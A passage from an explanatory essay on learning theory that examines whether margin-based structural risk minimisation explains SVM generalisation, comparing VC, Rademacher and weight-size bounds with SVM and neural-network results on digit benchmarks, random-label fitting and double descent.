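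Since M = 2/‖w‖, D²/M² equals D²‖w‖²/4, which is ‖w‖² when D = 2. Limits on ‖w‖² therefore provide the structure required for SRM. The first set contains the functions with ‖w‖² ≤ 1, the next those with ‖w‖² ≤ 2, and so on, and the limit on the VC dimension rises by one at each step. Minimising ½‖w‖² pushes the solution towards the smallest possible set, the slack term stands for training error, and C sets the trade-off between them. This is the argument for the third premise, and it explains how a method with millions of features could avoid overfitting.

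### The gap in the proof

The actual VC dimension of an SVM can be infinite. Burges proves this for the Gaussian kernel, K(x, z) = exp(−‖x − z‖²/2σ²), when the error penalty C can be set as high as necessary. Any number of points can be placed much further apart than the width σ. The kernel is then 1 between a point and itself and almost 0 between different points, so the points are almost at right angles to one another in feature space. They are therefore linearly independent, which means that planes can separate them into two classes in every possible way. Since this works for any number of points, the VC dimension is infinite. If the data must stay within a bounded region, the VC dimension is still infinite when the kernel can be made as narrow as necessary, but a lower limit on the width can keep it finite.

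These separations have very narrow margins, so they do not refute the idea that a wide margin limits capacity. With ℓ such points, half in each class, Burges's solution has αᵢ = 1 for every point, so ‖w‖² = ℓ and the margin is 2/√ℓ. For 10,000 points, the margin is 0.02 in a ball of diameter about 2, so D²/M² is about 10,000, or one for every training point. The narrow margin is a correct sign that the machine has memorised its data. But the VC bound applies to the whole set of functions from which training selects, including all those with narrow margins.

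Limiting ‖w‖² alone does not shrink the set of classifiers, because a classifier uses only the sign of w·x + b. Halving both w and b halves ‖w‖ and leaves every prediction unchanged, so the classifiers with ‖w‖² ≤ 1 are the same as those with ‖w‖² ≤ 1,000. The limit excludes classifiers only when the training points must also give values of at least +1 or at most −1. The sets then depend on the training points, but the VC bound requires the user to fix them before seeing the data. Burges calls the original argument "known to be flawed" for this reason, and cites a passage in Vapnik's 1995 book.

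A second problem, he adds, is that new points may lie inside the band, although no training point does. If the classifier gives these new points all the same class, or if they all count as errors, the VC dimension is higher than D²/M² + 1.

His solution is to use a family of classifiers for which the bound does hold, which he calls gap tolerant classifiers. Each consists of a ball of diameter D and two parallel planes a distance M apart. Points inside the ball but outside the band between the planes are assigned a class according to which side of the band they lie on. All other points get no class and count as correct. Because D and M are properties of the classifier and not of the sample, one can arrange these classifiers in nested sets before seeing the data and carry out SRM in full. Among the classifiers in each set that leave no training point unclassified, the procedure finds the one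 with the fewest training errors. It then picks the set with the lowest bound.

An SVM has to classify the points that a gap tolerant classifier ignores. Its expected risk is therefore that of the corresponding gap tolerant classifier plus its errors on points inside the band or outside the ball, which the bound does not cover. The inequality that Burges proves for gap tolerant classifiers in his appendix also gives a larger capacity term than the standard bound, 0.65 compared with 0.12 for h = 17 and 10,000 examples. He thought it "very reasonable to conclude" that SVMs gain a similar kind of capacity control, but he did not regard this as a proof.

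### The digit experiment and the leave-one-out bound

Burges had no proof, so he tested whether D²/M² was at least useful for choosing a kernel width. He trained SVMs with Gaussian kernels on 10,000 images of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels each, and tested them on 60,000 more. For each width he found D, the diameter of the smallest ball around the training data in feature space, by solving a second convex problem much like SVM training. He then replaced h in the VC bound with D²/M² + 1.

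In the case he plots, the bound and the measured error were lowest at the same width, and the bound was between about 0.35 and 0.7 over most of the range. The agreement was less exact for the digits 2 to 9, where the value of σ² that minimised the bound was consistently lower than the best value on the test images, but within a factor of two of it. The digit 1 gave no clear result.

This is good evidence that the margin is informative about expected risk. The bound was a hundred times too high, but it still gave a setting close to the right one in nine cases out of ten, without using any test data. But all the machines were SVMs with the same type of kernel, so the experiment provides no evidence about how an SVM compares with a neural network.

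Burges tested a second bound in the same experiment, based on leaving out one training point at a time. If the omitted point is not a support vector, retraining gives exactly the same surface, which still classifies the point correctly. Only support vectors can become errors. The share of omitted points that the retrained machine misclassifies is therefore at most the share of support vectors, and averaging over samples gives

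E[expected risk] ≤ E[number of support vectors] / ℓ

for a machine trained on ℓ − 1 examples. The proof is only a few lines long and needs no VC dimension, and it applies to real SVMs, including those with infinitely many features.

The bound was much closer to the measured error than the VC bound, but it was less useful for choosing the width because it had no minimum in the range that Burges tried. He knew of many cases in which the number of support vectors fell while the error rose, and wrote, "I have yet to find a use for this bound". It is even less helpful on noisy data. Every misclassified training point is a support vector, so the bound cannot be lower than the average training error. If an SVM trained on stock market data misclassifies 45% of its training days, the bound is at least 45%.

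A related theorem of Vapnik's uses the margin instead of the number of support vectors. For planes through the origin that separate the training data, the average expected risk is at most E[D²/M²]/ℓ. With D²/M² = 16 and 1,000 examples, that is 1.6%, compared with 32% from the VC bound. Evgeniou and colleagues quote a version for classification that uses either the number of support vectors or the margin term, whichever is smaller. They single it out as one that can be useful in practice, unlike the bounds that hold for every distribution. However, both theorems concern an average over all the samples that one might have drawn, so they give no level of confidence for the sample at hand. They also no longer apply if a user tries many kernels and picks the one with the smallest D²/M².

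### Bounds that allow the margin to depend on the data

John Shawe-Taylor, Peter Bartlett, Robert Williamson and Martin Anthony made the main repair, first presenting *A Framework for Structural Risk Minimisation* at a conference in 1996. The full version, *Structural risk minimization over data-dependent hierarchies* (1998), extends SRM to structures that the user chooses in response to the data. It uses a "luckiness" function, which measures how favourable a sample is to a given classifier. The user fixes this function in advance, but its value depends on the sample. For an SVM, luckiness is the margin. The guarantee is strong if the data have a wide margin and weak, though still valid, if they do not.

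This result uses the fat-shattering dimension to measure capacity. As MLweb's *Fat-shattering dimension* explains, it modifies the VC dimension by requiring the functions to separate the two classes by at least a fixed distance, not just get the signs right. Rescaling w now matters, because halving the function also halves that distance. For linear functions with limited ‖w‖, the measure can stay finite even with infinitely many features.

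Herbrich and Graepel restate the theorem in *A PAC-Bayesian Margin Bound for Linear Classifiers*. Their version applies to any linear classifier that gets all ℓ training points right. Let γ be the distance from the plane to the nearest training point, which is half of M, and let R be the largest length of a feature vector. With high probability, the limit on expected risk is proportional to 1/γ², apart from smaller terms. The theorem requires γ to be greater than √(32R²/ℓ), so for R = 1 and M = 0.5 it applies only when there are more than 512 examples. Burges knew the 1996 work when he wrote his tutorial and found its bounds "much looser than the VC bounds above, which are already very loose". He concluded that SRM alone did not rigorously explain why SVMs often predict well.

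Several groups then tried to tighten or extend the result. A single mislabelled point can make a guarantee based on the smallest margin useless, so Shawe-Taylor and Cristianini (1998), in *Robust Bounds on Generalization from the Margin Distribution*, derived bounds from the margins of all the training points. Cannon, Ettinger and colleagues (2002), in *Machine Learning with Data Dependent Hypothesis Classes*, extended VC theory to sets of classifiers that depend on the data, and proved that SRM over such sets is consistent.

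Herbrich and Graepel used a geometric argument instead. They represent each linear classifier as a point on a sphere. If a classifier has a wide margin, its plane can be tilted slightly without causing any training errors, so the classifier sits at the centre of a large cap of classifiers that all fit the data. Their bound is tighter when the cap covers a larger share of the sphere. Its dependence on the margin is exponentially better than in the earlier theorem, but the share covered by a cap of fixed angle shrinks rapidly as dimensions are added. With a Gaussian kernel, the effective number of dimensions equals the number of training points. The bound can then fall below 1 only if the margin, divided by the length of the feature vectors, is greater than about 0.92, which means that every training point must lie within about 23 degrees of the line perpendicular to the plane.

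Their result also suggests that the standard SVM maximises slightly the wrong quantity. Their bound depends on the angle between a point and the plane rather than the distance, and the two are equivalent only if all feature vectors have the same length. They tested this with polynomial kernels on two small data sets, one medical and one sonar, each split at random 100 times. Scaling the feature vectors to equal length lowered the error significantly at almost every polynomial degree. Scaling makes no difference for Gaussian kernels, because K(x, x) = 1 already gives every feature vector a length of 1.

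### A bound on what the machine minimises

Bounds based on Rademacher complexity come closest to making the third premise true. This measure, as the discussion of loose bounds noted, is how well a set of functions can match labels assigned by coin toss. Koltchinskii, in *Rademacher Penalties and Structural Risk Minimization*, showed that the usual penalties based on VC dimension are conservative upper limits on a penalty of this kind. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, define it, for a set F and random signs σᵢ, as

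R_ℓ(F) = E sup |(2/ℓ) Σᵢ σᵢf(xᵢ)|

where the supremum is over the functions in F. In general this is hard to calculate, because it involves finding the best function in F for random labels. For the linear functions in an SVM's feature space it is easy. Write φ(x) for the feature vector of x, leave out the threshold b, and let F contain all functions w·φ(x) with ‖w‖ ≤ B. The best w for a given set of signs points in the direction of Σσᵢφ(xᵢ), so the supremum is 2B/ℓ times the length of that vector. Random signs make most of the sum cancel, just as in the argument for D²/M², and its average length is at most R√ℓ. The complexity is therefore at most 2BR/√ℓ, whatever the number of features.

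Inserting this into Bartlett and Mendelson's margin bound gives the following result. With probability at least 1 − η, every function in F satisfies

expected risk ≤ (1/ℓ) Σᵢ min(1, ξᵢ) + 4BR/√ℓ + √(ln(2/η)/(2ℓ))

The first term is at most the average slack, and the second is proportional to the largest ‖w‖ allowed. An SVM trades off these two quantities. For some value of C, its solution is the function that minimises the average slack plus 4R‖w‖/√ℓ. This is because that function must have the lowest slack among all functions with the same ‖w‖ or less, and SVM training finds such functions as C varies. So, in a sense, an SVM does minimise an upper bound on expected risk.

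B has to be fixed before training, but ‖w‖ is known only afterwards. According to MLweb's *Margin-based error bound uniform in the margin*, such bounds can be reformulated to hold for all margins at once. A simple way is to list possible values of B beforehand and divide the permitted failure rate η among them. In the example with 10,000 points, covering a hundred values raises the bound by less than 0.01, not counting the effect of rounding ‖w‖ up to the next listed value.

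The table compares the guarantees for the running example, with R = 1, D = 2, M = 0.5 and so ‖w‖ = 4. It assumes that no training point has slack and uses η = 0.05 in the bounds that depend on it.

| Guarantee | Applies to | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC bound with h = 17 | Gap tolerant classifiers | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| D²/M² divided by ℓ | Separating SVMs, on average over samples | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
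| Herbrich and Graepel, Gaussian kernel | Any linear classifier without training errors | above 1 | above 1 |
| Bartlett and Mendelson | Any linear function with ‖w‖ ≤ 4 | 0.55 | 0.17 |

The bound that holds for real SVMs with high probability is thus weaker here than the VC bound, which lacks that guarantee. With 1,000 examples, about four years of daily prices, it exceeds 50%, the error rate of random guessing, even for a classifier with no training errors and a comfortable margin. Reducing the term 4BR/√ℓ to 0.05 would take 102,400 examples. The bound has the right qualitative form, since it rises with ‖w‖ and with slack and does not depend on the number of features. It therefore explains why an SVM with infinitely many features need not overfit, but it is far too loose to predict the error rate on a problem of ordinary size.

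These guarantees also do not depend on how the function was found. Bartlett and Mendelson's bound covers every function in the set, including one found by an algorithm that does not use the margin. The perceptron is one such algorithm, much older than the SVM, and it adjusts its weights only when it misclassifies a training point. A classic theorem of Novikoff's limits the number of corrections it makes on separable data to R²/γ², which is the same as D²/M², so 16 in the example. The finished classifier therefore depends on at most 16 training points, however many there are. In *From Margin To Sparsity*, Graepel, Herbrich and Williamson turned an improved version of this theorem into a bound on the perceptron's expected risk. Their bound depends on the margin that an SVM would achieve on the same data, although the perceptron does not maximise the margin. A wide margin therefore makes the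 problem easy for more than one method. Bounds based on the size of the weights also exist for neural networks.

### What changes for regression

The VC argument fails more completely for regression, which matters for forecasts of prices and returns. Evgeniou and colleagues report that, under either squared or ε-insensitive loss, the VC dimension of functions with ‖f‖ ≤ A is of the order of the number of features whatever the value of A, and infinite if there are infinitely many features. Limiting the weights therefore does not create the classes of increasing VC dimension that SRM, in its original form, chooses between.

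The VC dimension of a set of real-valued functions does not depend on how much their values differ between points. Two points count as separated if the loss is above some threshold at one and below it at the other, even if the difference is a billionth. Shrinking all the functions makes the differences smaller but does not remove them.

Their remedy is the V_γ-dimension, a relative of the fat-shattering dimension, which counts points as separated only if the losses are at least γ above the threshold or γ below it. For data in a ball of radius R and bounded targets, it is at most of the order of

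(R² + 1)(A² + 1)/γ²

or the number of features if that is smaller. This is finite for every γ above zero and rises with A. Sets of functions with increasing limits on ‖f‖ are then a proper structure, which the user can fix before seeing any data, and minimising training error within each set is consistent. Evgeniou and colleagues offered this as an answer to papers claiming that no such structure could justify SVMs.

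The numbers are very large, however. To keep training error within 0.1 of expected risk, their procedure sets γ at 0.1/48. With R = 1 and A = 4, the expression above is then about 7.8 million, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. They describe the bounds as "not practically useful". They also note that the theory covers fixing A and minimising the training error subject to that limit, while in practice users fix C and minimise the penalised sum.

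The same bound holds for squared loss and for ε-insensitive loss. Squared loss with this penalty gives a regularisation network, an older method that includes a form of radial basis function network. The theory therefore justifies SVM regression and a penalised network of that kind equally well, and gives no reason to expect the SVM to forecast better. Any advantage would have to come from the loss function rather than from SRM, for instance because ε-insensitive loss is less sensitive to extreme returns than squared loss.

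### How users choose C and the kernel

Minimising Bartlett and Mendelson's bound would determine C. For the simplified bound above, the solution satisfies C = ‖w‖/(4R√ℓ), which is 0.01 in the example with 10,000 points. In practice, as with other penalised methods, users choose C by cross-validation or a similar test. Evgeniou and colleagues say this is because the bounds are loose and because SRM would require solving a harder problem, with a nonlinear constraint, for every set in the structure.

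The user must also choose the kernel, which matters at least as much as C. An SVM memorises the data if its Gaussian kernel is too narrow and is almost linear if the kernel is too wide. Each width defines a different feature space, with its own D and M, so a guarantee for one width does not cover a search over many. Burges wrote that once the kernel is fixed, the user has only C to set, "but the kernel is a very big rug under which to sweep parameters", and he considered the choice of kernel perhaps the biggest limitation of SVMs.

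## Whether neural networks minimised training error alone

The fourth premise is true of one way of training a network. If the user fixes the number of layers and units and runs back-propagation until the training error stops falling, the procedure is ERM over a fixed set of functions, except that it may stop at a local minimum. Vapnik had this procedure in mind when he contrasted networks with SVMs in *Overview of Statistical Learning Theory*, and he added that network designers used heuristics to handle both capacity and training error. But many users of networks did more than minimise training error. When Vapnik presented SRM to neural-network researchers in 1991, before kernel SVMs existed, all his examples of it were neural networks.

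### Three structures for a network

Vapnik gave three ways to arrange the functions a network can compute in nested sets. One is to increase the number of hidden units. Each set then contains the one before, because a network with ten hidden units can compute any function that a network with nine can by setting the tenth unit's output weight to zero.

Another method is to keep the architecture fixed and limit the size of the weights, in practice by adding a penalty λ‖w‖² to the training error. Engineers call this weight decay, because at each gradient descent step of size s the penalty multiplies every weight by 1 − 2sλ. An SVM's objective has the same form, with the average slack as the training error and λ equal to 1/(2Cℓ).

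In an SVM, w contains only the weights on features that the kernel has already fixed, while in a network it also contains the weights that create the features, which makes the objective non-convex. A network that minimises the penalised sum still has the lowest training error among all networks with weights no larger than its own, since any better one would also have a lower sum. But without convexity, the best function in some of the nested sets may not minimise the penalised sum for any value of λ, and gradient descent may also stop at a local minimum.

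The remaining structure comes from preprocessing. The user blurs the input images, and more blurring gives a smaller set of functions.

Vapnik illustrated these ideas with digits from US postal codes, using 9,709 training examples, 2,007 test examples and a five-layer network developed by Yann LeCun and colleagues. Plain back-propagation gave a test error of 5.1%. With the same architecture, a special form of weight decay gave 4.1% and smoothing the input gave 3.95%. The best result, 3.3%, came from a local method, which fits a predictor to the region around each new case and adjusts both the size of the region and the capacity. People misread about 2.5% of these digits.

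These improvements involve few digits, with errors falling from 102 to 82, 79 and 66. The standard error of a 5.1% error rate on 2,007 digits is half a percentage point, but the comparison is more precise than that because every version was tested on the same digits. Vapnik got the three lower figures from colleagues by private communication. Still, the evidence he offered for SRM was that a regularised network beat an unregularised one.

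Even the network with 5.1% error had some capacity control in its design. It was a convolutional network, so each of its early units received input from only a small patch of the image, and units at different positions shared the same weights. These constraints greatly reduced the number of free parameters.

### What a penalty does to capacity

In *Structural Risk Minimization for Character Recognition*, Guyon, Vapnik and colleagues studied a simpler case the same year. They trained linear classifiers on 600 digit images by minimising squared error, and tested them on another 600. Each of an image's 256 pixels had a weight, as did a constant input, for a total of 257 weights.

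Rotate the axes of the input space so that the inputs are uncorrelated along them, and let vᵢ be the mean square of the inputs along axis i. Weight decay multiplies the unpenalised weight along that axis by vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ). Adding up these fractions gives an effective capacity:

h′ = Σᵢ vᵢ/(vᵢ + λ)

An axis with vᵢ ten times λ adds 0.91 to the sum, and one with vᵢ a tenth of λ adds 0.09. The penalty therefore removes the directions in which the images hardly vary, with little increase in training error. At the best λ, the effective capacity was about a third of the number of weights.

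| Capacity control | Linear classifier, test error | With products of pairs of pixels, test error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 3.3% |
| Weight decay | 6.3% | 1.5% |
| Weight decay and light smoothing | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| Weight decay and heavy smoothing | 4.3% | 1.3% |

Smoothing without weight decay had no effect. The blur is invertible, so a linear classifier can undo it with large enough weights unless weight decay penalises them. The classifier with products of pairs of pixels had 66,049 weights, more than a hundred for every training example, but at the best settings its effective capacity was only 196. This classifier closely resembles an SVM with a polynomial kernel, except that it uses squared loss.

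The test set was so small that an error of 0.8% meant only five misclassified digits. Guyon and colleagues also used the test error to help choose the settings, though they report that their bound on expected risk was lowest at the same λ. The effective capacity has the same theoretical weakness as D²/M² in an SVM, because it depends on the data and is not a VC dimension.

### Stopping early

A user can also limit a network's capacity without a penalty term by starting with small weights, monitoring the error on validation data during training, and stopping when that error begins to rise. Guyon and colleagues noted that this has an effect similar to weight decay.

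In the linear case, gradient descent starting from zero moves the weight along axis i a fraction 1 − (1 − 2svᵢ)ᵗ of the way to its final value after t steps of size s. With s = 0.05 and 50 steps, that is over 99% for an axis with vᵢ = 1 and 5% for one with vᵢ = 0.01. Weight decay with λ = 0.2 gives 83% and 5% of the same final values. Both methods fit the strong patterns in the data and mostly leave out the weak ones, and the number of steps controls how much is left out, as λ does in weight decay.

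In a network with hidden layers, small weights also keep each sigmoid near the middle of its range, where it is almost a straight line. The whole network then behaves much like a linear classifier, however many units it has, and becomes more flexible only as the weights grow.

In *Learning Algorithms for Classification* (1995), LeCun, Jackel and colleagues suggested that this happens even without anyone intending it. They had trained a fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, with about 123,300 weights on 60,000 digits. Its test error was only 1.6%, which they called somewhat of a mystery for a network of that size. They conjectured that gradient descent always passes through a phase in which the weights are small, so that capacity starts low and increases during training. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998),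 LeCun, Bottou and colleagues repeated the conjecture and described the process as "an almost perfect, if fortuitous, implementation" of SRM.

They also trained a convolutional network, LeNet-5, for 20 passes through the same data and did not see the overfitting that early stopping is meant to prevent. The test error levelled off at 0.95% after about ten passes, while the training error kept falling, reaching 0.35% after 19. They suggested that large, noisy steps may have kept the weights from settling into narrow minima, much as a penalty would.

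If these conjectures are right, the fourth premise is wrong. Back-propagation may work by lowering the training error alone, but the function it produces also depends on the starting point, the step size and the stopping time. LeCun and colleagues wrote in 1998 that more evidence and a better theory were needed.

### Bartlett's bound on the size of the weights

Theorists at first measured a network's capacity by its number of weights. In *What Size Net Gives Valid Generalization?*, Baum and Haussler considered networks with N hard-threshold units and W weights. They showed that if such a network misclassifies at most a share ε/2 of its training examples, it will very probably misclassify at most a share ε of new ones, provided that the number of training examples is of the order of (W/ε)·ln(N/ε). Koiran and Sontag proved that with smooth units the VC dimension can be as large as the square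 of the number of weights. For 123,300 weights that is about 15 billion, so on this basis 60,000 digits were far too few.

Bartlett (1998), in *The sample complexity of pattern classification with neural networks*, showed that the size of the weights can matter more than their number. He had announced the result two years earlier, and Bartlett, in *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important*, gives it in the following form. With probability at least 1 − η, every network f in the set satisfies

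expected risk ≤ (share of training points with the wrong sign or |f(x)| < γ) + √[(2/ℓ)(d·ln(50eℓ/d)·log₂(1250ℓ) + ln(4/η))]

Here d is the fat-shattering dimension of the set at scale γ/16. Like the margin bounds for SVMs, the first term counts a training point as an error unless the network classifies it correctly by a clear margin. Training on squared error with targets of +1 and −1 encourages such margins. If the mean squared error is 0.04, at most 16% of the training points can have the wrong sign or an output smaller than 0.5 in magnitude.

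Suppose a network has one hidden layer, no input exceeds B, and the absolute values of the weights into any unit add up to at most A. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ is at most B²A⁶ln(n)/γ⁴ for n inputs, regardless of the number of hidden units.

This is because a large network with small weights can be approximated by a small one. If each hidden unit's output lies between −1 and 1, we can sample k hidden units at random, each with a probability proportional to the size of its output weight. Averaging their outputs, each given the sign of its output weight, and multiplying by A approximates the full network with a mean squared error of at most A²/k. When A is 5, a sample of 400 units gives a typical error of at most 0.25, whether the full network has a thousand hidden units or a million.

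Bartlett pointed out that minimising a version of this bound means minimising a measure of training error plus a penalty on the weights, and he took this as support for weight decay and early stopping. A network trained with such a penalty therefore minimises an upper bound on expected risk in much the same sense as an SVM does, although gradient descent may not find the minimum.

The theory still favours SVMs, but the difference is one of degree. In the Rademacher bound for SVMs, the capacity term is proportional to the limit on ‖w‖, whereas in Bartlett's bound for networks it grows like A³ with one hidden layer and like A⁶ with two. Bartlett's bound also has very large constants. For d = 17, 10,000 examples and η = 0.05, its square-root term is 0.95, compared with 0.12 for the VC bound with h = 17. Bartlett offered the result as a plausible explanation of why large networks often predict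 well, but the bound is too loose to estimate how well a particular network will do.

### Support vector machines and networks on the same digits

Cortes and Vapnik compared SVMs and neural networks on the postal digits, with about 7,300 training examples. SVMs with polynomial kernels of degree 2 to 7 had test errors between 4.2% and 4.7%. The best network with a single hidden layer had 6.6%, and LeNet-1, the five-layer network from Vapnik's 1991 paper, had 5.1%. The SVM's error hardly changed between degree 2 and degree 7, although the feature space grew from about 33,000 to about 10¹⁶ dimensions, which is strong evidence that the margin controlled capacity.

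The published comparison is weak evidence that SVMs beat networks. LeNet-1's 5.1% error came from plain back-propagation, while Cortes and Vapnik had centred, straightened and smoothed the images for their SVMs. Smoothing alone had already reduced the network's error to 3.95%, slightly below that of the best SVM, though with a larger training set. The comparison was between an SVM with two forms of capacity control, the margin and smoothing, and a network with neither.

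The larger comparison used the MNIST digits, with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had collected its training digits from census workers and its test digits from high-school students, and recognisers with errors below 1% on the workers' digits did much worse on the students'. LeCun and colleagues mixed the two groups because most of their methods by then used SRM, which adjusts capacity on the assumption that training and test data come from the same source. Their 1995 paper, which Vapnik and Cortes co-wrote, thus describes a leading neural-network laboratory as using SRM routinely.

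The table gives the main results from 1995 and 1998. The uncertainty in each error rate is about 0.1 percentage points.

| Method | Knowledge of images built in | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer | None | 4.5–4.7% |
| Fully connected network, two hidden layers | None | 2.95–3.05% |
| SVM, polynomial kernel | None | 1.1% or 1.4% |
| Fully connected network, one hidden layer | Straightened digits | 1.6% |
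| LeNet-4 | Convolutional design | 1.1% |
| LeNet-5 | Convolutional design | 0.95% |
| SVM with virtual support vectors | Known invariances | 1.0%, later 0.8% |
| LeNet-5 | Convolutional design, distorted copies | 0.8% |
| Three LeNet-4 networks combined | Convolutional design, distorted copies | 0.7% |

Cortes and Vapnik obtained the 1.1% for the plain SVM, and Burges and Schölkopf the 1.4% with a slightly different technique. Neither SVMs nor fully connected networks use information about which pixels are neighbours, so both would do just as well if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way. The SVM had less than half the fully connected network's error, which is the best evidence from the digits that SVMs generalise better. It doesn't show that capacity control was the cause, because the two methods also used different features and losses.

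Using knowledge of images changed the ranking of the methods. Straightening slanted digits cut the error of a one-hidden-layer network with 300 units from 4.7% to 1.6%, and the convolutional designs matched or beat the plain SVM. SVMs also improved with such knowledge. Burges and Schölkopf added virtual support vectors, which are slightly altered copies of the support vectors with the same labels, and retrained the machine on them. DeCoste and Schölkopf (2002) used known invariances to train SVMs that reached the lowest MNIST error reported until then. Among the best results in the table, the differences between SVMs and networks are no larger than the uncertainty, and all of these methods used knowledge of images.

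The SRM trade-off also guided the design of the networks. LeCun and colleagues estimated the capacity of LeNet-1 from the way its training and test errors changed with the number of examples. They found that it had too little capacity for 60,000 digits, and built the larger LeNet-4 and LeNet-5 partly for that reason.

### How much an exact solution is worth

Defenders of SVMs can accept all this and reply that a network's capacity control depended on its designer, whereas an SVM's was part of the method. The MNIST benchmark supports them. Cortes and Vapnik had two weeks, enough time to build only one type of classifier. They chose a polynomial of degree 4 from their experience with the postal digits, did no preprocessing, and matched LeNet-4, the product of years of work on architectures. LeNet-5 needed a schedule of five step sizes, from 0.0005 for the first two passes down to 0.00001 for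 the last ones, and a fresh estimate of the error's curvature before every pass. An SVM user sets C and the kernel, and the computer finds the exact minimum.

The SVM's exact solution makes training more reliable and less work, which especially helps people who are not experts in neural networks, as most financial forecasters were not. An expert could often eliminate this advantage. LeCun and colleagues reported in 1998 that local minima did not seem to be a major problem for multilayer networks in practice, though they could not explain why. An SVM can also still overfit, despite its exact solution, if the user chooses C badly.

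The fourth premise holds only as a contrast between regularised and unregularised fitting. SVMs were always regularised to some degree, but users had to add regularisation to networks. Comparing an SVM whose C was chosen on validation data with a network of arbitrary size trained to convergence therefore mainly measures the benefit of regularisation. A comparison of the two methods themselves needs a network with weight decay or early stopping, tuned on the same validation data. A regularised radial basis function network, which Cao and Tay included in their experiments on futures prices, is also suitable.

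## Large networks that fit their training data exactly

Large networks can have almost no training error and still do well on new data. This contradicts a common reading of the first premise, that low training error does not ensure low expected risk. Many people take the premise to predict that a flexible predictor with almost no training error will do badly on new data. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman wrote in a standard 2001 textbook that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly", and Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, called this view still widely accepted. LeNet-5, an earlier and smaller network, had already suggested that this reading was too strong, because its test error stayed low as its training error approached zero.

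### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. They used two copies of each data set, one with the true labels and one with a random label on every image. With random labels there is no pattern linking images to labels, so one would expect training to fail or slow down a great deal.

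| Network and data | Labels | Explicit regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | Random cropping, weight decay | 100% | 89.05% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | None | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | None | 100% | 9.78% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | Altered copies, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
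| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |

Inception is a convolutional design, and dropout switches off units at random during training. The networks fitted the random labels with unchanged settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the network still fitted every label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to the 90% expected from guessing. Explicit regularisation helped on the true labels, especially on ImageNet, but the ImageNet network without it was still right 59.8% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

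Zhang and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any outputs exactly on n distinct points with d inputs each. The construction projects the points onto a line so that no two coincide, and gives each point a hidden unit that switches on just before it. The output weights can then be found one at a time, in the order of the points along the line. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 2,352 inputs each after cropping, this comes to 102,352 weights, far fewer than the 1.2 million in the smallest network in the experiment.

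Any bound that depends only on training error, the number of examples and the capacity of the set of functions is the same for the two unregularised CIFAR-10 runs, one with true labels and one with random labels, because all three quantities are the same. The expected risk with random labels is 0.90, so a bound that holds for that run must also be at least 0.90 for the true labels, where the test error was 0.14. Calculating the familiar capacity measures separately gives no better bounds. If the network can produce every labelling of its training set, its VC dimension h is at least the number of examples ℓ, and with h = ℓ the capacity term of the VC bound is already 1.30. The experiment also comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity, which is based on labels assigned by coin toss, and the result is near the maximum.

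None of this contradicts the mathematics. An error bound above 1 is still true, and a network with 100% training accuracy and 9.78% test accuracy is a clear example of the first premise as stated. The mistake was to infer that a network with high capacity and zero training error would predict poorly.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random labels rule out one possible defence of the older account, that training only ever uses a simple part of the set of functions. If that part were simple, a network trained on random labels would have a high training error as well as a high test error. This objection applies to any fixed set, but not to a measure that depends on the data, which could be small for true labels and large for random ones. Examples are measures based on the margin or on the length of the weight vector needed to fit the labels.

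### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues measured how test error changes as a model grows past the point where it can fit its training data exactly. Their simplest model has N random wave-shaped features and learns only the output weights, by least squares. When many sets of weights fit equally well, it uses the set with the smallest norm. As N grows, the model approaches a Gaussian kernel machine. They trained it on 10,000 MNIST digits.

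While N is far below 10,000, training and test error are close together, and adding features lowers both. As N grows further, test error starts to rise, producing the U-shaped curve that the SRM trade-off predicts.

At N = 10,000, each class has as many weights as there are examples, so in general exactly one set of weights fits every label. Fitting every label requires using features that are barely present in the data, and the weights become enormous. The classifier had no predictive ability at this point.

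Beyond 10,000 features, infinitely many weight vectors fit the training data exactly. Adding a feature can't lengthen the shortest of them, because giving the new feature a weight of zero preserves the old solution, and it usually allows a shorter one. The weights shrank as N grew, and the test error fell again, to below its lowest point in the first part of the curve. This second fall is why the curve is called double descent. The kernel machine, with infinitely many features, did better than any model with finite N.

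Ordinary networks behaved similarly. When a network with one hidden layer was trained on 4,000 digits, the peak came at about 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units. This is the number of examples times the number of classes. The same shape appeared with photographs, speech and text, and with random forests, which average many decision trees. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) traces sightings back to 1989. Belkin and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the peak partly because penalties and early stopping flatten it. They also doubted that the pattern applied to ImageNet, where examples times classes comes to about a billion, more weights than most networks had. That estimate of where the peak falls must be rough, since Inception V3 has fewer than 30 million weights and fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels.

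Double descent is evidence against the fifth premise even where the premise seemed strongest, in ranking machines that differ in a single setting. Here that setting is the number of features. As features are added beyond the peak in test error, VC capacity keeps rising while test error falls, so the VC bound ranks the machines in the wrong order.

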